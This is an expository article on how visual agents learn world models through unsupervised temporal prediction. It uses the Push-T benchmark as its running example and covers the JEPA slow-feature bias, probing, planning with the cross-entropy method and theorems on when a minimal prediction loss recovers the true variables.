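# Unsupervised temporal prediction in visual agents, and what prediction loss says about learned representations

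## How an agent can learn from images without reward

A visual agent receives images or video and chooses actions that affect what it receives next. Examples include a robot arm with a camera and a program that plays a video game from the screen. Unsupervised temporal prediction is a way to train such an agent from recordings. A neural network predicts what comes next in a recording, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and what actually comes next. Nobody has to annotate the images or score the behaviour. Researchers usually call the trained network a world model. It gives the agent a compact description of the scene, and it can also simulate actions before the agent takes them.

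The agent interacts with its environment in a loop. At time $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, here a camera frame, and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment changes, and the next frame $o_{t+1}$ shows the result. A recording of this loop is a long sequence of frames and actions.

Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train agents by trial and error, adds to this loop a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. This number carries little information. In the robot-arm tasks of *SAC Flow* (2025), the reward is minus the number of cubes in the wrong place. With four cubes, it has only five possible values, and it doesn't change while the arm is reaching for a cube. One 64-by-64 colour image from the same family of tasks holds 12,288 numbers. Much of the image is redundant, since most pixels repeat their neighbours or the previous frame, but it still shows the arm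 getting closer to the cube.

An agent needs more experience when its training signal carries little information. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, give the example of OpenAI's robot hand, which needed the equivalent of 100 years of practice to handle a Rubik's cube reliably. They also note that an agent trained conventionally on reward-scored recordings can do only the task that the rewards score.

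### Push-T, the running example

Push-T is a simulated tabletop seen from above. The agent is a small disc that can push a T-shaped block but can't grasp it, and each action is two numbers. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which adapted the task from earlier work, the block had one fixed target, and the score was the share of the target that the block covered. World-model researchers mostly use a later version from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), in which the agent receives a goal picture and both the block and the disc must end up in the positions shown.

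Five numbers describe the layout: two for the disc's position, two for the block's position, and one for the block's angle. The agent receives only the frame, not these numbers. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), the official success criterion requires the joint position error of the disc and block to stay within 20 units on a 512-by-512 canvas, and the block's angle to be within about 20 degrees of the goal. An agent can place the block perfectly and still fail because the disc stopped in the wrong spot, so *Search or Scoring?* also reports a block-only score.

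Zhou and colleagues generated their training data by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise, which produced 18,500 recordings. Although this data is reward-free, it is full of competent pushing, so it shows the block moving far more often than data from random actions would.

### One training step

The sizes below come from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a small world model that learns directly from pixels.

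1. **Encode.** The encoder, a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, turns the current frame into a vector: $z_t = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_t)$. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 192 numbers. This vector is the representation, and later parts of the system use it in place of the image.
2. **Add the action.** Successive frames lie five commands apart, so $a_t$ bundles five two-number commands into ten numbers.
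3. **Predict.** The predictor, with weights $\phi$, guesses the next representation: $\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t)$.
4. **Compare.** The encoder processes the frame that really came, and the prediction loss is the squared distance between guess and outcome: $L = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$.
5. **Adjust.** The training program works out how $L$ would change with each weight and moves every weight a little the other way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \partial L/\partial\theta$, and likewise for $\phi$. The step size $\eta$ is small.

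Suppose the disc sits just left of the block and the five commands move the disc right. A predictor that has learned only how the disc moves will predict the disc's new position but leave the block where it was. The disc has pushed the block, so if the representation records the block's position, the error is large and training adjusts the weights towards accounting for contact. This repeats over many batches of recorded steps.

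A single frame doesn't show speed, so the predictor often gets several. When Zhou and colleagues raised the number of past frames from one to two to three, the success rate on Push-T rose from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.92. The predictor must not have access to the frame it is predicting. Without the mask that blocks later frames, the success rate with three frames was 0.08, because the network could copy the target frame during training but didn't have that frame when acting.

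Every prediction in this procedure starts from a real frame, however bad the previous guess was. That is called teacher forcing.

The loss on the training recordings can fall because the network memorises them. Researchers therefore also measure the held-out loss, which is the same error computed on recordings not used for training. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) and *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) both train on 90% of the episodes and hold out 10%. Splitting by whole episodes matters because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of test frames into the training set.

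Held-out recordings do not protect against another failure, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same vector $c$. The predictor then only has to output $c$, so the loss is exactly zero on any recording, old or new. The representation, however, contains no information about where the block is. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by freezing an encoder that has already learned from other images. Maes and colleagues instead add a loss term that penalises representations that fail to spread out.

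*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports results on representation collapse in Push-T. With a frozen encoder, the representations had a spread of 1.00 and the agent succeeded 90% of the time. When the encoder kept learning without the term added to prevent collapse, the spread fell to 0.11 and success to 14%, though that run also used a higher learning rate, so the missing term may not be the whole cause. With the term in place, the learning encoder did as well as the frozen one.

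Prediction loss can be tiny even when the representation carries no information, so researchers also test the representation directly with a probe. They freeze the encoder, train a small model to predict a known quantity from $z_t$, and compare its predictions with the true values. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues probe for the disc's position and the block's position and angle.

### From predicting to acting

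To predict more than one step ahead, the predictor repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, a process called a rollout: $\hat z_{t+2} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$. Errors can accumulate because each step after the first starts from a prediction instead of a real frame.

Planning uses rollouts to choose actions. The encoder turns the goal picture into $z_g$, and each candidate plan gets a cost, the squared distance between where its rollout ends and the goal:

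$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of predicted steps. Finding a cheap plan is then a search problem, and the usual tool is the cross-entropy method, which is guesswork with feedback. With the settings of Maes and colleagues for Push-T it goes like this:

- Draw 300 plans at random from a bell curve. Each plan is five bundles of five commands, or 50 numbers.
- Roll out each plan in the model and compute its cost.
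- Keep the 30 cheapest, and move the centre and width of the bell curve to match them.
- Repeat for up to 30 rounds, then use the centre of the final curve as the plan.

The agent may therefore imagine as many as 9,000 futures to choose one plan, which is not guaranteed to be the best. It carries out some or all of the plan, takes a new frame and plans again. In the main protocol of *When to Refine* (2026), the agent executes all 25 commands in a plan before it replans and has 50 commands in total, so it plans at most twice per episode.

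Replanning helps because the new frame removes the error the rollout had built up. When Zhou and colleagues compared it with carrying out a single plan without new frames, success rose from 0.74 to 0.96 on a task with a wall and a door. On Push-T it rose from 0.86 to 0.90, a difference of two episodes out of 50. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) puts the smallest difference that a 50-episode test can resolve at roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, so the Push-T gain could be noise, but the wall gain almost certainly isn't. Sampling matters more than replanning. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with gradient descent on the actions, success on Push-T without replanning dropped from 0.86 to 0.28.

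Training only lowered the model's average prediction error on recorded actions, but planning requires ranking possible plans correctly, most of which do not appear in the recordings. Researchers call this gap objective mismatch.

### Two more test environments

TwoRoom, from Sobal and colleagues, is simpler than Push-T. A dot has to travel between two rooms through the only door in the wall, and two numbers describe its state. *LeFlow* (2026) explains that the task is difficult because the wall blocks the straight path to the goal, so the agent has to head for the door first.

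OGBench-Cube is harder to model visually. In this one-cube version of a task from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to a given place in a three-dimensional scene. For the recordings, a script controlled the arm, picking the cube up and putting it down at random spots. The usual dataset has 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each.

Success rates on these tasks depend on how success is defined. *Zhengrong* (2026) counts a TwoRoom episode as solved when the dot is within 16 pixels of the goal. The strict version in *Action-Consequence Alignment* requires a distance of less than 8 pixels and a legal crossing of the doorway. On Cube, the usual rule is that the cube must end within 4 centimetres of its target, regardless of where the arm is. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) warns that random actions already score high under that rule, so a Cube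 result means little without the random-action score for comparison.

Many of these tests are also short. Maes and colleagues take the goal picture from 25 steps after the starting frame in the same recording. This guarantees that the goal is reachable, but it also means the agent never needs a long plan.

### Four things to predict

"Predicting what comes next" covers four different training tasks, and they teach different things.

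| Task | Given | To predict | On Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next observation | frames so far | next frame | Where will the disc and block be? |
| Next observation given an action | frames so far, action | next frame | Where will they be if the disc moves right? |
| Inverse dynamics | two successive frames | the action between them | Which push turned this frame into that one? |
| Behaviour cloning | current frame, often a goal | the agent's own next action | Which way would the demonstrator move now? |

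Predicting the next observation without the action works on any video, including video without recorded actions. But the network then has to guess the intentions of whoever made the recording. If the disc could go left or right, knowing how blocks behave doesn't determine which it will do. Giving the network the action removes that uncertainty. Planning also requires the action as an input, because a planner compares the outcomes of different actions.

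Inverse dynamics and behaviour cloning both predict the recorded action, but an inverse model also takes the outcome as input. On Push-T, the disc's displacement is nearly enough to infer the action, so the representation has to track the disc but needn't encode much about a block that didn't move. Sobal and colleagues use inverse dynamics as an extra loss term to prevent collapse, and *Sensorimotor World Models* bases its whole approach on it.

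A cloning model produces behaviour directly, without search or an outcome to evaluate. It also copies its demonstrators' habits. *Diffusion Policy* found that a Push-T agent can reach the contact point equally well from the left or the right. A cloned agent that averages the two paths would drive into the block.

### Labels, rewards and recordings

In supervised learning, a person labels each image with the right answer, such as the block's angle, and the network learns to reproduce it. In reward-driven learning, the agent instead receives a score for its behaviour. Unsupervised prediction takes its targets from the recording itself, so many researchers call it self-supervised.

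The absence of reward labels doesn't by itself distinguish prediction from reinforcement learning, which can also work without them. An algorithm can pick any recorded state as a goal and assign a reward of 1 for reaching it, with no human scoring. Park and colleagues call this kind of goal-reaching fully unsupervised.

Sobal and colleagues compared the two approaches by training both on the same reward-free recordings. On TwoRoom with plentiful good data, prediction plus planning reached the goal 79.6% of the time, less often than five methods that learn a policy directly, which succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time. When the researchers trained on a few maze layouts and tested on new ones, only the planner solved the task. Flipping the sign of the planner's cost also let it steer the agent away from a given state without retraining the model. These results suggest that prediction is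 most useful when the layout or task may change.

### A short history

The idea dates from around 1990. *An on-line algorithm for dynamic reinforcement learning and planning in reactive environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) described how recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step, can learn a model of the environment, including future reward. *Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes a companion design from 1990, in which a world model learned to predict the environment's reactions and a controller earned reward for the model's errors. This drove the controller towards whatever the model could not yet predict. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) improved plans by gradient descent through a chain of learned models and tested this on a robotics application and on balancing a pole.

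Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the design to images. They recorded 10,000 runs of random driving in a car-racing game, then trained an encoder to compress each frame and a recurrent predictor to forecast the next one, both without reward. Reward trained only the controller, which had 867 parameters, while the encoder and predictor together had about 4.8 million. The controller averaged 906 points when it used both the encoder and the predictor, and 632 when it used the encoder alone. A score of 900 counts as solving the game. Part of the gain from the predictor may come from memory rather than prediction, because its internal state also holds information about earlier frames. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the work an explicit homage to the 1990 design, with a new toolkit.

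Several later systems, including DreamerV3, went back to predicting rewards along with observations. Reward-free work resumed with Zhou and colleagues in 2024. In June 2025 Meta introduced V-JEPA 2, a model that learned from video and could then control robots in unfamiliar surroundings. By November 2026 *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* had demonstrated a planner of this kind on a real six-jointed arm with two cameras. Each call to the planner takes 1.2 seconds and returns two actions, but the arm works at ten actions per second.

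## Why predicting the future can teach useful features

Nothing in the training step described above refers to a task, yet researchers expect the resulting representation to serve an agent that later has to push a block to a goal. The expectation rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A good predictor must keep whatever in the past bears on the future.
2. In video, that is mostly the state of the scene: where objects are, how fast they move and what touches what.
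3. A representation of limited size favours this state over surface detail.
4. Tasks depend on the same state.

If all four hold, the representation contains the information a task needs before anyone chooses the task. Researchers have built counterexamples to each, so the strength of the argument depends on how often ordinary recordings resemble the counterexamples.

### A good predictor keeps what bears on the future

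The first premise has an exact form. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, call a summary $\eta$ of the past sufficient when it carries as much information about the future as the complete past does:

$$I[\eta(\text{past});\ \text{future}] = I[\text{past};\ \text{future}]$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation holds exactly when any two pasts with the same summary lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows. A sufficient summary can therefore drop only those differences between pasts that don't change these probabilities.

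The smallest sufficient summary of the past merges all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. In one of Shalizi and Shalizi's test sequences of As and Bs, the Bs always come in runs of even length. After an odd number of Bs the next letter must be B, and otherwise A and B are equally likely. The summary therefore needs only one bit, which records whether the current run of Bs is odd. A fixed window of recent letters is not enough to recover that bit, because a long run of Bs can fill the window and make it impossible to tell whether the count is odd.

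*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) proves that any representation sufficient for a given prediction must contain enough information to recover the smallest sufficient summary, although it may contain other information too. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore represent the information relevant to that prediction, whatever its design.

Such a summary has two classical forms, the belief state and the predictive state. Suppose something hides the block from the camera in Push-T. A belief state lists the probability of each possible block position, given all frames and actions so far, and Bayes' rule updates the list after every new frame. *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model* (2014) describes a belief state as a finite summary from which one can compute any prediction about the future. A predictive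 state doesn't use hidden positions. *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* (2017) defines it as a list of expected values for features of the next few observations, with the features chosen so that these values determine the probabilities of the observations themselves. A trained network computes neither list explicitly, but if its predictions are as good as possible, such a list must be recoverable from what it computes.

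Models are usually trained to predict only the next frame, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the whole future. If a hidden timer will open a door in ten frames, a model doesn't need the timer's value to predict the next frame until just before the door opens. According to Shalizi and Shalizi, a summary that suffices for predicting the next step also suffices for the whole future if it can be updated from its own previous value and the new observation alone. In the timer example, a summary meets this condition only if it includes the timer's value. A predictor that receives only the last three frames, like the one Zhou and colleagues used on Push-T, has no such running summary, so it can't retain information about anything that left the picture before those frames.

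The argument that prediction teaches useful features concerns the best possible predictor, so its guarantee applies only when the loss has reached its minimum. A low loss is not enough, because real networks find shortcuts. At a high frame rate almost nothing moves between frames, so a model that repeats the last frame has a low average error without representing motion. Its remaining error occurs where something moves, and a model can remove that error only by representing the motion.

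The objection is harder to answer for a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) such as LeWorldModel, which predicts its own representation instead of the frame. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) points out that a collapsed representation trivially predicts itself. A regulariser can rule out collapse, but the remaining requirement is still circular, because the representation only has to keep whatever bears on the future of the things it keeps. A JEPA could meet that requirement by representing only a small and useless part of the scene.

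### Most of what bears on the future is the state of the scene

The second premise looks obvious in Push-T. The positions and velocities of the disc and the block, the block's angle and the next action are enough to predict almost exactly where everything will be one step later, and the colour of an individual pixel adds nothing. Mechanics works this way in general, so people expect the premise to hold for other videos of moving objects.

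Prediction fails to teach useful features when something irrelevant is also easy to predict. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), an earlier paper by Sobal and other colleagues, tested this with a dot moving on a square. The training data was a million sequences of 17 frames, with actions that gave the dot's displacement. The background was either random noise or a photograph, and it either changed every frame or stayed fixed within a sequence but differed between sequences. The researchers then trained a linear probe to read the dot's position.

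The JEPAs did well with a changing background, and unlike a model trained to reconstruct frames, they needed no retuning as the noise got brighter. They failed to capture the dot when the background was fixed, even after tuning. The reconstruction model still worked with fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

A short calculation explains the failure. Let the encoder ignore the dot and copy some background values $s$ into the representation. The background doesn't change, so the next representation is also $s$, and a predictor that returns its input is always right:

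$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(s, a) - s \rVert^2 = \lVert s - s \rVert^2 = 0$$

Different sequences have different backgrounds, so the representations are well spread out rather than collapsed in the usual sense, and the penalties against collapse are zero as well. The total loss is as low as it can be, even though the representation contains nothing about the one object that moves. The paper suggests that a driving model trained on dash-cam video could fail in the same way, by encoding clouds instead of the behaviour of other road users.

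The fixed background is consistent with the first premise. Every later frame will contain it, so a sufficient summary of the frames would include it alongside the dot. It is a problem for the second premise, that the state of the scene makes up most of such a summary. How often that premise fails depends on the recordings. In Push-T the background is identical in every episode, so copying only the background would give every frame the same vector, which the penalties against collapse prevent. A robot trained in a thousand kitchens sees a different background in each, so copying it would give different vectors for different kitchens. Success on the usual benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for the second premise, because their designers left out most of what could make it fail.

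### A small representation has to choose

The third premise is the usual argument for predicting representations. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* describes a common motivation for JEPAs, which is that they prioritise abstract features over fine detail. The leaves of a tree flutter unpredictably, so an encoder that is free to omit details should omit the leaves, because storing each one would only add error. The dot experiment with changing noise supports this.

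But the same pressure acts on anything that is hard to predict, including fast objects. Researchers call the result a bias towards slow features. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this bias with simple games in which every variable is known. Its version of Pong has a fast ball, two bats that the agent controls and a slowly changing scoreboard. The researchers trained LeWorldModel on ten million episodes and probed the representation for each element. The table gives the probe's error, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

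| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The trained representation was worse for playing Pong than one from random weights. The default model encoded the score almost perfectly but left out the ball and the bats, even though it had room for them. Pong's state takes six numbers, not counting velocities, and the representation has 192. In a side-scrolling game, the model kept the sky and the row of hearts but lost the dinosaur that the player controls. Tuning fixed most of the problem in Pong but did almost nothing for a third game, a kind of golf. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, report a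 related failure in highly dynamic scenes, even in models that have avoided collapse. They call it physical representation laziness.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, offer an account of what a limited representation selects. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA keeps the set of features $S$ whose present values carry the most information about the same set's next values, among all sets that exactly fill the representation:

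$$\max_{S}\ I\big(Y_t(S);\ Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

Here $Y_t(S)$ denotes the values of the features in $S$ at time $t$. A slow feature scores well on this measure because its present value nearly determines its next one. Whether a feature is slow depends on the time between frames, so an encoder can keep a feature at one frame rate and drop it at another. The formula also suggests why the spare capacity in Pong didn't help. An encoder can fill any amount of space with ever finer descriptions of something that hardly changes, without adding error.

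Whether a model learns a feature therefore depends on what else is in the picture. Levy and colleagues trained small JEPAs on collages of photographs, limiting the representation to three numbers. When they made one pair of photographs easier to predict from each other, the representation of a second, unchanged pair got worse. Similarly, a robot's visual representation could lose information about a cup when someone puts a more predictable object, such as a clock, next to it.

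Limited capacity removes noise, but it favours features that are predictable over one time step, and these capture the state of the scene only when the important objects move slowly enough. One way to counteract this, used by Karmann and colleagues, is to subtract each frame from the next, which cancels everything static, and train a second network to predict an encoding of this difference image from the representations of the two frames. The two representations must then contain whatever changed. This method produced the results in the bottom row of the table and also improved planning in four control environments with distracting static backgrounds. It works, but it had to be added to the prediction loss after someone noticed that the ball was missing from the representation.

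### Tasks need the same state

Ni and colleagues give conditions under which the last premise can be proved. They compare three kinds of representation. The first can predict the next observation and the expected reward. The second can predict its own next value and the expected reward. The third contains enough information to compute the long-run value of every action under the best behaviour, and so to identify the best actions. Under these conditions, every representation of the first kind is also of the second kind, and every representation of the second kind is also of the third, but the reverse is not always true.

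Every link in this chain assumes that the representation can predict reward, but the agents in this subject train without reward. When a single frame shows everything relevant, a representation that can reconstruct the frame meets all the other conditions too, including reward prediction, because it keeps all the information in the frame. A JEPA isn't trained to reconstruct the frame, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

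Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, built the worst case for prediction. The agent receives 12-by-12-pixel images in which one corner patch is light or dark. The patch determines which action earns a reward, but it is set at random at every step, and the agent can't influence it. The rest of the image is a pattern that evolves predictably. A probe on the JEPA's representation identified the patch 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Giving the predictor the agent's actions made no real difference, and enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the probe's accuracy only to about 56%. The representation hadn't collapsed, since it described the background in detail.

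When Pendharkar added a reward-prediction term and labelled only 2% of the transitions with rewards, the probe's accuracy rose to 77%. With all transitions labelled, it reached 100%. Reconstruction also kept the patch, along with every irrelevant detail.

Levy and colleagues answer that Pendharkar's patch is unusual because nothing else in the image depends on it. By contrast, a traffic light's current colour helps to predict whether a cyclist waiting at it will ride off, even though nobody can predict from one frame when the light will change. A representation that includes the cyclist therefore predicts better if it also includes the light.

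They tested this with a collage of two photographs and a two-coloured light. At each step a new photograph replaced one of the two, and with probability $q$ the light determined which one was replaced. As $q$ rose, probes could read the light more accurately, even though its next colour was always equally likely to be either of the two. The experiment is small, with three-number representations and three training runs per setting, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size in natural video.

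The two findings are consistent, and the traffic light example seems closer to ordinary life. Most things that are relevant to a task affect something visible. The exceptions are cues that had no visible effect in the recordings. If nobody in the recordings sorted jars by their labels, the wording of a label doesn't help predict what happens next, even if a later task depends on it.

Details that rarely change pose a different problem. The bias towards slow features helps a model learn details that are constant within each recording but differ between recordings, like Pong's score over a short stretch. But averaging the loss over frames makes the model less likely to learn a detail that is almost always the same everywhere. For example, if a warning lamp lights up in one frame out of 10,000, a model that ignores the lamp is wrong about it only in that frame. This barely changes the average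 loss, even though a task may depend entirely on that frame.

### Early evidence from games

Before the current world models, researchers tested a looser version of the argument, that learning from the structure of recordings, without reward, gives an agent useful features. In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) first checked that features were worth learning. They trained agents on Atari games by reward, erased the output weights that chose actions and estimated future scores, and trained the agents again. The agents recovered far faster than they had learned the first time, so much of the original training time must have gone into learning to interpret the screen.

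They then trained encoders on frames from random play before any reinforcement learning. In one task, the network had to identify which frame in a short sequence had been replaced with one from another moment. This requires some knowledge of how the game moves, but it isn't forecasting. In other tasks, the network had to infer the actions between frames or classify the reward. Pre-training let agents reach 95% of the best score 1.4 times as fast on average.

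Results varied widely between games. After training on the swapped-frame task, agents ended with 105% of the ordinary score on Qbert, 61% on BeamRider and 37% on Breakout. The network found the swapped frame most reliably in BeamRider, 98.6% of the time. Combining three tasks gave between 99% and 111% of the ordinary score on all six games, but one task was reward prediction, so that result isn't reward-free.

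In *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder without any reward signal. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast, trains the network to match a frame with the one from a few steps later, picked out from among hundreds of others. A small layer shifts the first frame's code towards the later frame's, but the network learns only to associate frames that are close in time and never produces a forecast.

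Agents using these encoders matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all six simulated control tasks and on five of eight Atari games. In a laser-tag game where random play almost never scores, the agent trained on reward alone kept a score of zero, while the agent with the unsupervised encoder learned to play. In a maze task, the agent matched ordinary training only when its encoder was trained on more of the high-reward episodes, so the encoder's training data depended on reward.

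Breakout was among the failures, and the cause resembles the Pong result. The weaker encoder relied heavily on the paddle to tell frames apart. The paddle was enough because most of the incorrect frames it had to rule out came from other episodes or distant moments. Stooke and colleagues then filled each training batch with runs of neighbouring frames, which share the features that change slowly. The encoder now had to distinguish frames a moment apart, and its activity shifted to the area around the ball.

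These experiments support the claim that reward-free training on sequences can produce useful features. They provide less evidence about whether prediction loss indicates how useful those features are. Stooke and colleagues' encoders usually picked the right frame more than 90% of the time, yet across environments this accuracy did not correlate strongly with how well the agents played.

### When the lowest loss recovers the true variables

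The four premises concern what a representation contains, not how it is arranged. A planner that measures distances between representations also depends on the arrangement. If the encoder has stretched and folded the space of block positions, two vectors can be close even though the block positions they represent are far apart.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain assumptions the lowest possible loss rules this out. LeJEPA is a training method that pulls the representations of successive frames together and prevents collapse by making the representations follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. LeWorldModel uses the same Gaussian regulariser.

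The theorem imagines a world with $N$ hidden variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_N)$, such as positions and angles. An unknown process turns them into a frame, and the encoder turns the frame into a representation $h(z)$, also of $N$ numbers. The theorem assumes that:

- the variables are independent of each other and each evolves on its own;
- their distribution is the same at every time step;
- each step adds random noise that doesn't depend on the current value;
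- the variables are Gaussian with variance 1, and the step is $z' = r z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $r$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values.

The loss is the average squared distance between successive representations. Because the regulariser fixes the variance of each component of $h$ at 1, expanding the square gives

$$L = \mathbb{E}\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2 = 2N - 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)]$$

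The last term sums the correlations between each component and its own next value, so minimising the loss means finding the components most correlated over time.

Here the Gaussian assumption does its work. Any component can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares of the variance $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ that add up to 1. The part of degree $d$ has a correlation of exactly $r^d$ with its next value. Roughly, the next value of a variable contains $r$ times the current one, so its square contains $r^2$ times the current square. The correlation of the whole component is

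$$w_1 r + w_2 r^2 + w_3 r^3 + \dots \le r$$

With $r = 0.9$, a linear component has a correlation of 0.9, a quadratic one 0.81 and a cubic one 0.729. Every bit of curvature moves variance from a larger number to a smaller one, so the maximum is $r$, and only a purely linear component attains it. Putting $r$ into the loss for all $N$ components gives the floor:

$$L \ge 2(1-r)N$$

A representation that reaches the minimum prediction loss is a linear function of the true variables. Its components must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, so that function can only be a rotation or reflection. Up to this rotation or reflection, the encoder has inverted the process that made the images without access to the true variables.

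Rotations don't change distances, so the planning cost from the first section equals the squared distance between the true states. Klindt and colleagues prove that for costs of this kind, planning in the representation gives the same best plan as planning with the true variables.

They also prove a converse, that only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery in worlds that satisfy the first three assumptions. For other distributions, the most predictable feature still always rises or always falls with a variable, but not in a straight line. If a position wanders at random along a track and is equally likely to be anywhere on it, the most predictable feature is half a cosine wave. This function keeps positions in the right order but squeezes them together near both ends, so a planner would underestimate distances there.

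#### A worked case

Real training never quite reaches the floor, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the damage. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the floor, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the components are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. With $D = \delta / (2r(1-r))$, the mean squared distance between the representation and the best-fitting rotation of the true variables is at most

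$$D + (\varepsilon + D)^2$$

For two variables with $r = 0.9$, the floor is $2 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.4$. If the measured loss is 0.45 and the regulariser has worked perfectly, then $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. This gives $D = 0.05/0.18 \approx 0.278$, so the error is at most $0.278 + 0.077$, or just under 0.36. This bound is about 18% of the two true variables' total variance, which is 2. A representation with no linear relation to the variables would have an error of 4.

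The same gap of 0.05 means very different things at other values of $r$:

| Correlation $r$ | Floor | Loss | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 8.9 (no guarantee) |

The bottom row has by far the lowest loss, but it is also the only row whose bound is useless. When frames are very close together, every feature is almost perfectly correlated with its next value, so a curved representation barely increases the loss. We therefore can't tell much about a representation from the size of its loss alone. We also need to know the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows for real video.

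#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers a method that compares each representation directly with the next, without a predictor network. A flexible predictor, like those in the world models of the first section, could make up for a distorted encoding, so that the loss no longer penalises the distortion. Klindt and colleagues tested this with eight variables and found almost no change. The recovery score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a neural network. This is encouraging, but the neural network result is experimental and not part of the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover learning the effects of actions.

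Independence is the assumption that the running example, Push-T, most clearly violates. The block moves only when the disc pushes it, so the variables do not evolve separately, and contact is the most important thing to model correctly. The positions are also confined to a canvas, whereas Gaussian variables are unbounded.

Klindt and colleagues measured what can happen when the assumptions fail. They trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, with $r$ at 0.9 or above, a linear function of the angles explained 95% of the variance in the representation. When the images came from recordings of an agent trained to reach targets, a linear function never explained more than 50%. Several assumptions failed at once in those recordings, so the experiment doesn't show which ones were responsible. The researchers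 recommend collecting data by something close to a random walk. That advice doesn't suit a task like Push-T, where random movement rarely moves the block.

They also varied the size of the representation, which bears on the third premise. When the encoder had fewer than eight numbers to represent the eight true variables, it kept as many directions as would fit, almost intact, and lost the rest, instead of storing all of them less accurately. An agent with too small a representation may therefore represent some parts of the scene very accurately and miss others entirely.

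### Separating the variables

Recovery up to a rotation is enough for measuring distances, but it leaves the variables mixed. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup left without disturbing a knife beside it. If one number in the representation combines the positions of the cup and the knife, changing that number does not correspond to moving only the cup. A linear probe can separate the two positions, but it needs labelled examples.

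A Gaussian distribution with equal variance in all directions stays the same when rotated, so any criterion that depends only on the distribution of the representations gives every rotation the same score. Further training on the same objective therefore doesn't help distinguish between rotations.

Zheng and colleagues look for a signal in how the observations depend on each variable, rather than in the distribution. They define a variable's footprint as the set of observed quantities it affects. Suppose one variable affects only quantities 1 and 2, and another affects only 3 and 4. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees replaces them with their scaled sum and difference, each of which affects all four quantities. Mixing enlarges the footprints, so searching for the rotation that makes them smallest overall can undo it.

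They prove that this search recovers every variable individually, up to its sign and position in the list, under two conditions. First, no two variables may have the same footprint, though footprints may overlap or lie inside one another. They call this condition Structural Diversity. Second, the effects of different variables on the same quantity must not cancel out in a fixed proportion. This second condition holds for almost all sufficiently smooth processes. The method needs no labels or image reconstruction, and it works on an already trained encoder.

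Structural Diversity is a demanding condition when the observed quantities are raw pixels. The disc in Push-T can go anywhere on the canvas, so its horizontal and vertical coordinates each affect every pixel at some time. Because both coordinates affect the same set of pixels, the search cannot distinguish them. The method would need observed quantities that depend on some coordinates but not others. It also starts from a representation that is already a linear function of the true variables, so the assumptions of the earlier theorem, or some other guarantee of linear recovery, must hold first.

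## Predicting pixels or predicting learned features

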